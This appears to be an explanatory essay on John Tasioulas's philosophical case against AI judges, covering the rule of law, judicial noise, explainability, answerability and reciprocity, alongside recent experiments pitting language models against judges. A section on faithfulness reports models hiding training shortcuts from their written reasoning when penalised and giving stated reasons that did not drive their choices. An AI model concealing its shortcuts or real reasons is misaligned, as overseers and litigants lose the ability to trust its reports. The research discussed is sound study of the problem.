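# John Tasioulas on AI judges, the rule of law and a right to a human decision

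## The case for AI judges and the rule of law

An AI judge is an AI system that gives legally binding decisions in particular cases, in place of a human judge. Software such as COMPAS, which some American courts have consulted in sentencing, only informs the court by estimating how likely an offender is to reoffend. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, calls a machine judge an "AI adjudicative tool" and argues that its decisions can lack something of value even when they are correct. The NSW Bar Association's *AAL* (2025), a notice for a public lecture in Sydney, lists him as Director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford and Senior Research Fellow of Balliol College.

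The argument runs through five texts:

- *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveys its subject under five headings. Under one of them, "inherent significance", Tasioulas asks whether handing a task to a machine can be a loss even when the machine performs it well. His examples include jobseekers whose applications no human ever reads, and offenders who receive their sentence from a robot.
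- *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, rejects the view that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences. Tasioulas defends an ethics with many distinct values, in which procedures count as well as outcomes.
- *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), a book chapter that began as a lecture in Vienna in October 2021, contains the full argument about judges.
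- "AI Ethics with Aristotle" (June 2024), a white paper with the political theorist Josiah Ober, ends by proposing a human right to a human decision.
- The Sydney lecture of 2 September 2025 had the title "What's Wrong With AI Judges?". According to the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025), the paper that Tasioulas presented there was the 2023 chapter, with a commentary by Justice Kristina Stern.

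The chapter considers only the kind of judging that appeal courts do, which Tasioulas describes as reaching a decision in accordance with the law on a given set of facts. He focuses on machines that replace judges rather than assist them, because replacement shows the values at stake more clearly. He leaves aside what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management, where technology removes the choice to break a rule, for example by disabling the car of someone who has missed a payment.

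Tasioulas also sets aside the most familiar complaints about AI judges. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has described three: that a machine escapes democratic accountability, that it cannot bend a rule to avoid injustice in an unusual case (known as equity), and that it does not respond to pleas for mercy. Tasioulas has defended equity and mercy in earlier work, but philosophers dispute their place in a courtroom (Kant called equity "a mute divinity"), and he regards all three values as distinct from the rule of law. He wants to test AI judges against the rule of law because it is the value they seem best able to serve.

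### The thin conception and congruence

Legal philosophers disagree about how much the "rule of law" covers. On a thick conception, it includes substantive ideals such as democracy or human rights, and the British judge Lord Bingham called it the nearest thing we are likely to have to a universal secular religion. On a thin conception, it consists only of formal and procedural requirements. Tasioulas holds the thin view and takes his list from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws must be general rules, announced in advance, that apply only to future conduct. They must be clear, be consistent with one another, demand only what people are able to do, and stay fairly stable over time. Officials must also act in accordance with the law as announced. Fuller called this last requirement congruence, and it matters most in the debate about AI.

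Congruence matters because people plan around the law. A rule giving a tenant thirty days to pay is no use to her if she pays on the twentieth day and the court evicts her anyway. Fuller thought congruence was the most complex of the eight principles because many things can destroy it, including misreading of the law, bribery, prejudice, indifference and stupidity.

Tasioulas has a tactical reason for choosing the thin conception and a principled one. The tactical reason is that AI has the best chance of satisfying it, since every substantive ideal added to the rule of law makes the standard harder for a machine to meet. Most defenders of thick conceptions also accept the formal requirements, so a problem that arises on the thin view is a problem for nearly everyone. The principled reason is that an account of the rule of law should pick out one value among others and explain why its parts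 belong together. The thin conception does both, because its requirements are all formal or procedural and none of them amounts to justice or legitimacy as a whole. Thick conceptions tend to turn the rule of law into another name for justice or legitimacy.

This choice also constrains Tasioulas. He later argues that the way a machine judge reaches decisions falls short of the rule of law, and he has to derive that conclusion from congruence itself. If he needs anything richer, he has brought back a thick conception under another name. To derive it from congruence, he argues that the eight principles chiefly serve people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and decide accordingly.

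### The case for the machine

In setting out the practical case for AI judges, Tasioulas cites figures from Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology: only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and the courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Voters rarely reward spending on courts as they do spending on hospitals. A system that decided cases quickly and cheaply, at the standard of a human judge, would bring legal protection to people who now have none.

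An AI judge might also do better than human judges. Human judges get tired, hold prejudices, take bribes, fear powerful people and make mistakes about the law, and each of these failings can lead to decisions that depart from the law. If engineers can build a system with fewer of these failings, its decisions will be more congruent with the law than those of the judges it replaces.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a test of this idea in a 2019 article, "Chief Justice Robots". It adapts the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human questioner cannot tell it from a person. As Tasioulas reports Volokh's version, a panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by an AI and by human judges, and the AI passes if its judgments persuade the panel at least as well as the human judges' do. Volokh would then, in principle, let the AI replace judges. Expert lawyers expect a judgment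 to fit the law, so an AI that strayed from the law would fail.

An obvious worry is that an AI judge does not follow law at all. A deep-learning system consists of layers of connected nodes with numerical weights, and those weights need not correspond to any statute or legal principle. Tasioulas distinguishes complying with a rule, which means letting the rule guide the decision, from conforming to it, which means only reaching the decision the rule requires. Volokh thinks conformity is enough, writing that "what matters is the result, not the process". Susskind makes a similar point with what he calls the AI fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a machine can do a person's work only by copying how the person does it. Just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings, a machine might match the best judges through processing power and vast amounts of data.

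The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony, supplies the argument with the most evidence behind it. Their 2021 book *Noise* separates bias, which is systematic error in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variability in judgments about like cases. Tasioulas sets out their three kinds:

- Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might sentence more harshly after a weekend defeat for the local football team.
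- Level noise is variation in average severity from judge to judge.
- Pattern noise is variation in what different judges are severe about. One judge is hard on minority defendants and lenient with middle-class ones, and a colleague is the reverse.

Their worst example comes from the American asylum system. A study of applications randomly assigned to judges found that one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Because the assignment was random, differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. Sunstein's remedy is an algorithm, which gives the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday, and after five successful applications as after five failures. He admits that an algorithm can be free of noise and still wrong, if it is consistently biased. He and his co-authors also mostly recommend algorithms as aids to human judges, not as the replacements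 that Volokh would allow. But they hold that noise can sometimes violate rights, which the asylum figures make easy to believe.

Tasioulas accepts much of this but distinguishes two kinds of variation. When decisions vary because some of them depart from the law, that plainly breaches congruence. But lawful decisions can also vary where the law leaves a range open, as when a statute allows a sentence of two to five years, and it is less obvious that the rule of law forbids this. He counts such variation against human judges for the sake of argument, although his own view of sentencing gives him a reason not to.

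### Objections about outputs

Before turning to process, Tasioulas challenges the advocates on the quality and effects of the decisions, which their own case relies on. A system that learns from unrepresentative data will be biased, and it may fail to extend a rule to facts that nobody foresaw. In 2019 he gave the example of COMPAS, which predicted reoffending within two years with about 70 per cent accuracy. But it mistakenly labelled black offenders high-risk twice as often as white offenders, and mistakenly labelled white offenders low-risk twice as often as black offenders. In 2023 he agreed with the book *System Error* that, without strong evidence such as a randomised trial of human against automated decisions, the hope that AI will advance the rule of law is "nothing more than wishful thinking". Litigants might also game a machine judge by withholding information or feeding it false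 or irrelevant claims.

Even if AI decisions were reliable, Tasioulas expects their widespread use to do harm. People would lose skill in judging, because debating a hypothetical case does not train the mind as deciding a real one does. The styles of legal reasoning that suit machines would crowd out others that are equally lawful. And people might come to feel that they no longer have a part to play in law. He offers no data for these forecasts, and even cites the philosopher John Zerilli's doubts that judges would defer to sentencing software as readily as critics fear. The loss of skill should trouble Volokh most, because his test relies on a panel of lawyers who can tell a good judgment from a bad one, and that panel would become harder to fill if the legal system stopped training judges.

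In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas adds an objection to the argument from noise. He holds that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every mix of them. A person may be better suited to teaching than to surgery and still have no single best career, only several that are no worse than one another. Legal decisions can have the same structure. He complains that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat bail as essentially a forecast of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, which leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. Two sensible judges can weigh these factors differently without either being wrong, so much of what looks like noise may be acceptable variability. In the 2019 article, Tasioulas had gone further and argued that variability can be good, because a judge with a range of sentences available can show mercy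 by choosing a lenient one.

Reasonable disagreement cannot plausibly account for a range from 5 per cent to 88 per cent among asylum judges whose applicants were randomly allocated. The objection has more force in ordinary sentencing, but nobody can tell from a spread of sentences how much of it reflects reasonable disagreement and how much reflects irrelevant influences such as the weekend's football results. Treating like cases alike is a real demand on a legal system, but Tasioulas says there is no guarantee of one best way to weigh it against a judge's freedom.

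### What experiments have found since 2023

In 2023 Tasioulas wrote that no AI adjudicative tool had ever passed anything like Volokh's test. Large language models have since made that remark outdated, at least as a guide to what machines can do.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have run two direct comparisons of AI with sitting judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment independently varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was more or less consistent with precedent. The portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges' decisions. GPT-4o's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by the portrayal, much like those of law students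 in the same experiment. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* puts adherence to precedent at over 90 per cent for the model and 85 per cent for the students. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which a driver gives a friend a lift, crashes and injures the friend, and the court must decide which state's law governs the claim. Posner and Saran varied where the accident took place, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got every case right in a comparison with 61 federal judges. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, according to *How Do AI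 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Sunstein's argument overlooks one reason that perfect score is impressive. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so unlike a fixed formula it can answer the same question differently on two occasions, but on this question it did not. However, *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, and Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion that the standard confers. Posner calls the models formalists and points out that law students are formalists too, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Some of the models in *Silicon Formalism* departed from the law as judges did, but GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did, and Posner and Saran think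 language models are moving toward strict formalism. If they are right, that lends some support to Tasioulas's worry about narrowed styles of reasoning.

Incommensurability poses a problem for one study of sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that language models proposed with the average sentence that human judges gave, because nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, and the study suggests that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately than judges. The finding is good evidence that the models are less noisy, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate, because anything that reliably produces a typical sentence will be closer to the average than a group of individuals who differ. If several sentences are equally justified, a judge who chooses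 one that differs from the average has not made a mistake.

In the experiment that most resembles Volokh's test, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from a language model. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, as Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. They also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. Volokh's test is harder, because his panel would read full judgments in contested cases. But Posner already finds AI opinions difficult to tell from human ones, so it would be unwise to rest an argument on AI failing that test.

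A pass might not settle anything. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article critical of using language models to interpret law, argues that supporters of the practice treat a persuasive opinion as proof of a principled process, even though their own experiments show that a machine can produce persuasive, law-like prose without legal reasoning. This objection would not move Volokh, who never claimed that the process was principled. It would persuade only someone who already thinks that the process matters.

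Of the objections to AI judges' outputs, gaming has gained the most support from recent work. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of differing ability act as advocates and 20 models or model set-ups act as judges, all receiving the same prompts. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* reports that every major model was susceptible to persuasion and that the quality of the argument could significantly sway its decision. Good advocacy sways human judges too, and a judge whom no argument could sway would be a bad one. Still, a party with a better advocate could win a case it would otherwise lose on the same facts, which is a kind of unequal treatment that Sunstein's noise-free algorithm was supposed to end.

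Results are also more mixed where the law applies a "reasonable person" standard. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots matched human judgments well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others. The strongest results so far are on clear questions of law with fixed facts. That is close to the kind of judging Tasioulas chose to write about, so the complaint that AI is unreliable at it is much weaker than it was in 2023.

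### Diagnosis and sentencing

Tasioulas's main claim does not depend on that complaint, because it assumes that the machine does well. In the 2022 essay, he compares two uses of AI. When a patient may have cancer, the most accurate diagnosis may be all that matters, and whether it comes from software or a doctor makes little difference. When a court sentences an offender, he thinks that using a robot judge sacrifices something important, including a form of reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if its sentence is likely to be less biased and less noisy than a human judge's. He means this to hold even if every case has a single correct sentence, and he does not rest it on incommensurable values.

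Tasioulas had drawn the contrast more tentatively in 2019. He wrote that the human factor might not matter at all in diagnosis, but that it seemed "intelligible" to give it weight in sentencing, even if fewer decisions were sound as a result. He added that refusing bail does not condemn a person as a sentence does, so there is more room to rely on prediction in bail decisions.

These arguments appeal to an intuition that Volokh can say he does not share, but the comparison with bail suggests a basis for it. A diagnosis only has to establish whether a tumour is present, which does not depend on anyone's decision, whereas a sentence is something one party does to another in the name of a community, and it carries blame. Medicine also involves more than accuracy, as Tasioulas knows. His 2023 chapter opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* in which the good doctor explains the illness and prescribes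 nothing until the patient agrees. Someone might gladly accept a diagnosis from a machine and still want that conversation before surgery.

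## Explainability: the reasons behind a decision

Plato's passage also describes a second doctor, who treats slaves. He learns by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. Tasioulas likens him to a machine-learning system that has learned from a vast amount of data. Both may prescribe the right treatment. Tasioulas needs a premise about the purpose of the rule of law to show why a right answer is not enough in court.

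### Rational autonomy

Tasioulas's premise is that the rule of law chiefly serves rational autonomy. He describes this as the capacity to step back from one's desires, habits and social pressures, weigh the reasons for and against a course of action, judge what is right overall and act on that judgment. It covers the choice of ends as well as means. He treats this capacity as a vital part of human dignity, which is how he understands Fuller's remark that departures from the rule of law are "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent".

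Law that meets the formal requirements respects this capacity only by letting people take the law into account when they plan, whether or not the law is good. Full respect would also require protection from torture and poverty, and access to education and health care, but on the thin conception these are not part of the rule of law. Tasioulas accepts that the rule of law also serves predictability, liberty and democracy, but he treats these as secondary. If predictability were the main purpose, a machine whose decisions always matched the law would provide nearly everything the rule of law is meant to provide, and Volokh's argument would succeed.

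Suppose the tenant who pays on the twentieth day, when the rule gives her thirty, wins only because the court's software has learned that clients of her law firm usually win. The decision matches the law, but Tasioulas thinks congruence also requires the court to decide for her because the law is on her side, and to justify the decision to her by applying law she could have considered before she acted. Such reasons help her understand the decision and challenge it if it is unlawful. They also give her some assurance that the court dealt with her arguments and that its decision did not match the law by coincidence.

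The point about coincidence ties the demand for reasons most closely to congruence. Someone who plans around a rule relies on courts to decide by that rule. A court that based its decisions on the name of the law firm would fail the tenant's neighbour, who also paid on time but hired someone else. Tasioulas adds that officials who are guided by law offer a distinctive kind of predictability, because people can foresee decisions by understanding the reasons behind them instead of spotting a pattern in what officials do.

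Volokh could accept much of this and still judge the machine only by its results. He could test it on the neighbour's case and thousands of others, and reject any system that based its decisions on the law firm involved. He and Tasioulas would disagree about a machine that passed every such test. Tasioulas would still say that the tenant should have the real reasons, because giving them respects her as someone who can reason. This claim about respect follows from congruence only if one already accepts that respect for autonomy is the main point of the rule of law.

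### Four questions for a machine

Tasioulas then asks four questions about an AI judge, with deep learning chiefly in mind. The first is whether any explanation of its decision is available. The developers may have one but keep it secret, to protect their intellectual property or to stop people gaming the system. Or nobody may have one, because the system keeps revising itself in response to new data and its developers cannot fully understand the result. The legal scholar Emily Berman has argued that more powerful algorithms are likely to be more opaque, in which case courts would have to balance explainability against accuracy. Secrecy is the easier problem to fix, since a state can refuse to buy software that outside experts are not allowed to inspect.

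The explanation may also be so technical that only a specialist in machine learning could understand it, and Tasioulas sees no real comfort in knowing that an explanation exists without having any idea what it is. Most laypeople cannot understand many appeal judgments either, but a lawyer can restate a judgment in terms that the client could have used when deciding what to do, and nobody could do the same with a table of numerical weights.

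An explanation that people can understand may still fail to justify a decision. Tasioulas's example is a deep-learning system that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by checking for snow. Its answers might have been overwhelmingly correct, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. His legal example is Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000 past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. Everyone can understand the explanation that a party lost because of who the judge was, but it does not justify the loss. Tasioulas grants that such a system is valuable for prediction and might even be useful for deciding cases, but it would not be deciding them by applying the law.

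Finally, even if the machine produces a proper legal justification, it may have composed it after reaching the decision. Volokh deliberately allows for this. He asks an AI judge only to "articulate reasons supporting the decision", not to explain why it reached its result. Tasioulas calls a justification that had no influence on the decision a "fool's gold version" of congruence. He adds that in some cases one AI system makes the decision and another explains it.

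### Do language models give their real reasons?

Tasioulas gave his lecture in 2021, before chatbots could write a passable legal opinion. Current language models give reasons in ordinary English and cite statutes and precedents. Their text seems to be the right kind of explanation and one that people can understand, so the main question now is whether those reasons produced the decision.

Officials have already begun to use such text. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the plan aimed to cut the work on each from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell Tech, fears that referees will approve whatever sounds plausible, and argues that a legal opinion should reflect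 real engagement with the case.

Tasioulas cites an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had a statutory duty to consider certain representations but relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". An official under such a duty who doesn't consider the required material breaks the law, even if the decision is sensible. So even someone who cares only whether officials comply with the law must look at how they decided. This supports Tasioulas's argument, but only where the law imposes such a duty, and a legislature that wanted AI judges could remove it.

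Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) notes that unfaithful explanations are particularly dangerous in law, where they can look principled while hiding bias or arbitrariness.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested the faithfulness of seven models that anyone can download. They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the law they asked about. For example, they asked a model whether the facts showed a violation of the right to private and family life, and then whether the same facts showed a violation of the ban on torture. They also asked it to name the law it relied on. Across four sets of tasks, the models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers.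 But their verdicts changed with the law in only 30 to 76.7 per cent of the European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3 to 50 per cent of questions about confidentiality agreements.

Those figures overstate the problem, because the same facts can violate two laws or neither, in which case giving the same verdict twice is correct. For the confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at the twelve cases per model in which the right answers differed. The verdict should have changed in all of them, but it changed in 50 to 66.7 per cent.

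Even this does not prove that the models ignored the law they cited, because they got only 57.7 to 76.7 per cent of the answers right. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time, and whose errors on the two questions are unrelated, would get both right in 49 per cent of cases and both wrong in 9 per cent, so its verdict would change in 58 per cent. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for most of the shortfall. The samples were also small, usually 30 cases per model, and the models were weaker than GPT-5, which made no errors in Posner and Saran's experiment.

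Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a result relevant to how developers might train an AI judge. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model left 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

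Volokh's test could create similar pressure, because training a system to pass it might make the system's opinions more persuasive but less connected to its actual reasons for a decision. Google's run involved shortcuts in training, not legal judgments, so this remains a risk to check for.

Other experiments plant a hint and check whether the model mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier test that put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests become less informative as models improve and the hints stop influencing their answers. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

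Mayne and colleagues showed a second model one of the first model's answers and had it predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once with the first model's explanation and once without. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation produced. If the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, it would have added 9 of the 30 missing points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual figure was 11 to 37 per cent. Models also explained their own answers slightly better than other models did, which suggests that they have some access to their own workings.

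But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the stated principle cannot have settled the choice. Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas of this sort, supplying 6 per cent of the possible improvement, against 42.8 per cent for predictions of diabetes. Appeal judges often have to weigh competing considerations, which is more like resolving a moral dilemma than predicting diabetes, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what a court could expect.

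The way developers train a model also seems to matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test that deletes single steps from a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of the six tasks, and 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

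On this evidence, the reasons that language models write are often connected with their decisions, but not closely enough for a court to rely on them without first testing the particular system on the kind of case it would decide. Tasioulas allows that the problem might be solved, perhaps by returning to older "expert systems" that follow rules stated in ordinary language. So his worries about explanation count against many machines but do not rule out machine judges in principle.

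### Human judges are opaque too

Justice Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, written for the Sydney lecture, writes that his analysis fits how many judges see their own work, as reasoning towards a conclusion rather than back from it. Tasioulas expects critics to object that he compares AI with an idealised judge, when real judges' minds are often black boxes and their published reasons are often little better than rationalisations. Sunstein claims that algorithms are in some respects less of a black box than human reasoning.

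The experiment with federal judges and GPT-4o supports the critics. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant swayed the judges but not the model, and few judges would write in an opinion that they had found the defendant sympathetic.

Tasioulas replies to Sunstein that an explanation must be of the right kind, and that a statistical correlation does not justify anything. This reply works against Lex Machina, but less well against a language model that offers legal reasons. Judge and model then both give reasons of the right kind, and the doubt about both is whether those are the actual reasons for the decision. The model may even be easier to check, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times and change one fact at a time, whereas a judge who has decided a case cannot consider it afresh.

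Stern adds a political version of the objection. Autocratic governments encroach on judges' independence, and even in democracies the highest courts can become politicised. She writes that under such influence it may be hard to be confident that a judge's stated reasons reflect everything that led to the decision, even when the judge is ethical and well-intentioned. AI might then have advantages over human judges that it would not have over a truly independent judiciary. But she also notes that governments could influence the algorithm, and that judges will probably neither build these systems nor understand how they work. She quotes a warning from the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers that political branches and private companies could undercut judicial independence through the design and training of AI. A government that can pack a court can presumably also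 choose the court's software, and a single change to that software would affect every case at once.

Tasioulas has two replies to the general charge of opacity. One is that people should be slow to trust an algorithm's hidden logic the way they trust human minds, because a shared human nature helps us to interpret one another. This argument has some merit. Litigants and their lawyers have seen ambition and prejudice before, so they know to look for them in a judge, but nobody would think to check whether a judge was relying on snow. Familiarity can also mislead. People accept a judge's rationalisation partly because it is the kind of reason they would have given themselves, and the federal judges' shared humanity with the defendant may have led them away from precedent.

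Tasioulas also replies that human judging has value because it could at least meet the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. His chapter predates Stern's commentary and does not discuss politicised courts, but his position allows an answer. A judge who hides a political motive is failing at something a judge can do, and colleagues, lawyers and voters can demand better. This answer offers little to someone who must soon appear before a politicised court. As a point about explanation, it also depends on the claim that no machine could ever decide a case because of the legal reasons it gives. Neither the results for o4-mini nor Tasioulas's own remark about expert systems supports so strong a claim.

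## Answerability and reciprocity: who stands behind a decision

An expert system whose rules anyone could read, and whose legal reasons actually produced its decisions, would satisfy all of Tasioulas's demands for explanation. He thinks it would still fall short of a human judge because it could not take responsibility for those decisions.

According to Tasioulas, a human judge can make three commitments:

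- to follow the law, as a set of standards that give judge and litigants alike reasons to act;
- to make decisions match the law, both in general and in each case;
- to a particular decision, as the one that accords with the law in this case.

In the case of the tenant who had thirty days to pay, the judge can accept that the law deserves to be followed, resolve to apply it even if the landlord is a friend, and conclude that payment on the twentieth day was on time. Because she could have done otherwise at each stage, the parties and the wider community can hold her answerable for what she did.

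Tasioulas holds that a machine can make none of these commitments. Making one involves standing back from the options and weighing the reasons for each, including the option of not supporting the legal system at all. The expert system can check a decision against the law, but it has not committed itself to following the law. It applies the thirty-day rule because its designers programmed it to, and it would apply a monstrous rule in the same way.

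Tasioulas's claim is about what judges can do, so the fact that some judges care only about their salaries doesn't refute it. Such a judge could still commit herself to the law, and a litigant can reasonably complain that she has not.

### Why a losing litigant might care

Tasioulas thinks answerability has value in itself, because people can value it even when they vehemently reject the decision. He suggests this is part of the reason litigants want their "day in court" even when they expect to lose. Volokh, by contrast, values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficient decisions.

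The behaviour of litigants does not show who is right, since someone with a weak case may go to court for the small chance of winning, or to put a grievance on record. Tasioulas also draws a comparison with choosing a life partner. Most people would want to make that choice themselves, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. This shows that how a decision is made can matter apart from its result. But the comparison concerns people's control over their own lives, and a litigant does not make the decision in court, whether the judge is a human or an AI.

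His position allows a more direct answer. A tenant who loses her case can resent a human judge who seems careless, or respect one who seems mistaken but honest. Those reactions make sense only towards someone who could have decided differently for a reason. If a machine decides wrongly, the tenant can report a fault, but the only people she can blame for the decision have never heard of her.

Defenders of AI judges reply that the officials who decide to use the system, and the engineers who choose its training data, design and performance measures, are responsible enough. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" but objects that a particular kind of responsibility is missing. They answer for the system as a whole to everyone it affects, often without foreseeing its individual decisions, whereas a judge answers to a particular person for a particular decision. A minister who bought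 the software could tell a tenant that it is right 99 times in 100, but that would not amount to standing behind the ruling against her.

People already accept some legal consequences that nobody stands behind in this way. If a statute imposes a fixed fine for a late tax return, a computer can issue it without any official thinking about the taxpayer. So direct answerability probably matters most where a decision calls for judgment, as in contested appeals, and much less for the routine claims that make up a large part of many courts' backlogs.

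### Doctors, trials and fellow citizens

Tasioulas's third value is reciprocity, by which he means the mutual recognition and exercise of rational autonomy, not an exchange of benefits. He finds it in Plato's comparison of two doctors. The free doctor takes the patient and his friends "into partnership", learns from the patient as well as teaching him, and relies on persuasion, so that the patient takes part in his own cure. The slave doctor does not listen, and prescribes "with all the arrogance of a tyrant". Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should open with preambles explaining their purpose. Tasioulas applies it to the courts, with the difference that an AI judge is unable to reason with the people before it, whereas the slave doctor could reason with his patients but does not.

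A doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, but a landlord and tenant in court want different results. They share the law with each other and with the judge. Following Fuller and the legal philosopher John Finnis, Tasioulas describes officials who are committed to applying known rules and citizens who plan by them. The law binds both sides, and each uses its reason and relies on the other to do the same.

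In a trial, the parties argue that they acted lawfully, and the judge answers them with reasons. Tasioulas cites work by Antony Duff and others on the criminal trial as a way of calling offenders to account, which has value beyond finding out who is guilty. An AI judge could also receive arguments and change its decision in response to a good one. But unlike a human judge, who must obey the law and can be fined for parking illegally, it has no conduct of its own for the law to guide.

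Reciprocity exists at two main levels. One is between human beings, who can all try to act on good reasons, including those the law provides. The other is between members of a political community, who do the same under their own law. A foreign judge sitting by invitation could offer a litigant the first but not the second. Tasioulas concedes that reciprocity can lose much or all of its value if decisions systematically depart from the law, or if the law is grossly unjust.

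Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes a similar idea, role-reversibility, which requires that the person who judges could one day be in the position of the person judged. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that democratic government needs this from human judges but argues that it may not need it from AI judges, because new technology can make it possible to have a substantive good without the formal ideal that usually accompanies it. For example, human judges who were exempt from the law might apply it carelessly or oppressively, whereas a machine has no privileges to protect. This is a good objection if role-reversibility is only a safeguard. Tasioulas would reply that reciprocity is also a good way for people to relate to one another, whatever abuses it prevents.

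### The jury objection

In her commentary, Stern points out that juries give no reasons. Courts rely on jurors to follow the judge's directions but cannot test whether they did. She argues that, by Tasioulas's standards, a jury's verdict lacks explainability and reciprocity, along with the accountability that reasons can provide, yet society accepts it. She suggests that the problem with automated decisions may instead be "the total absence of the human and moral framework" that people associate with justice.

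Tasioulas's chapter, written before her commentary, describes the jury as an attempt to widen reciprocity by letting citizens without legal expertise take part in judging. This partly meets her point about reciprocity, because defendants are judged by fellow citizens and may later serve on juries themselves. It does not meet her point about explanation, because a convicted defendant never learns why the jury believed one witness over another. The jury also does little for answerability, because jurors commit themselves to a verdict but reach it as a group and don't have to defend it.

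Tasioulas could make two further replies. First, his chapter is about appeal judges, who apply the law to given facts, whereas juries mostly decide what the facts are, and a defendant can often appeal to judges who do give reasons. Second, he could accept that juries sacrifice some explanation for participation, since he does not claim that explanation outweighs everything else. But then a supporter of AI judges can propose giving up some participation for speed and consistency. Juries show that a legitimate court can do without one of Tasioulas's values in part of its work, so he needs an argument about how much the others matter.

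### What people want from a judge

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with criminal offenders, reports that they prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human might make more errors: "They want that human touch." Tasioulas takes the remark from Hannah Fry's book *Hello World*. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her remark is an impression, not a measurement, but it concerns people who have been sentenced themselves.

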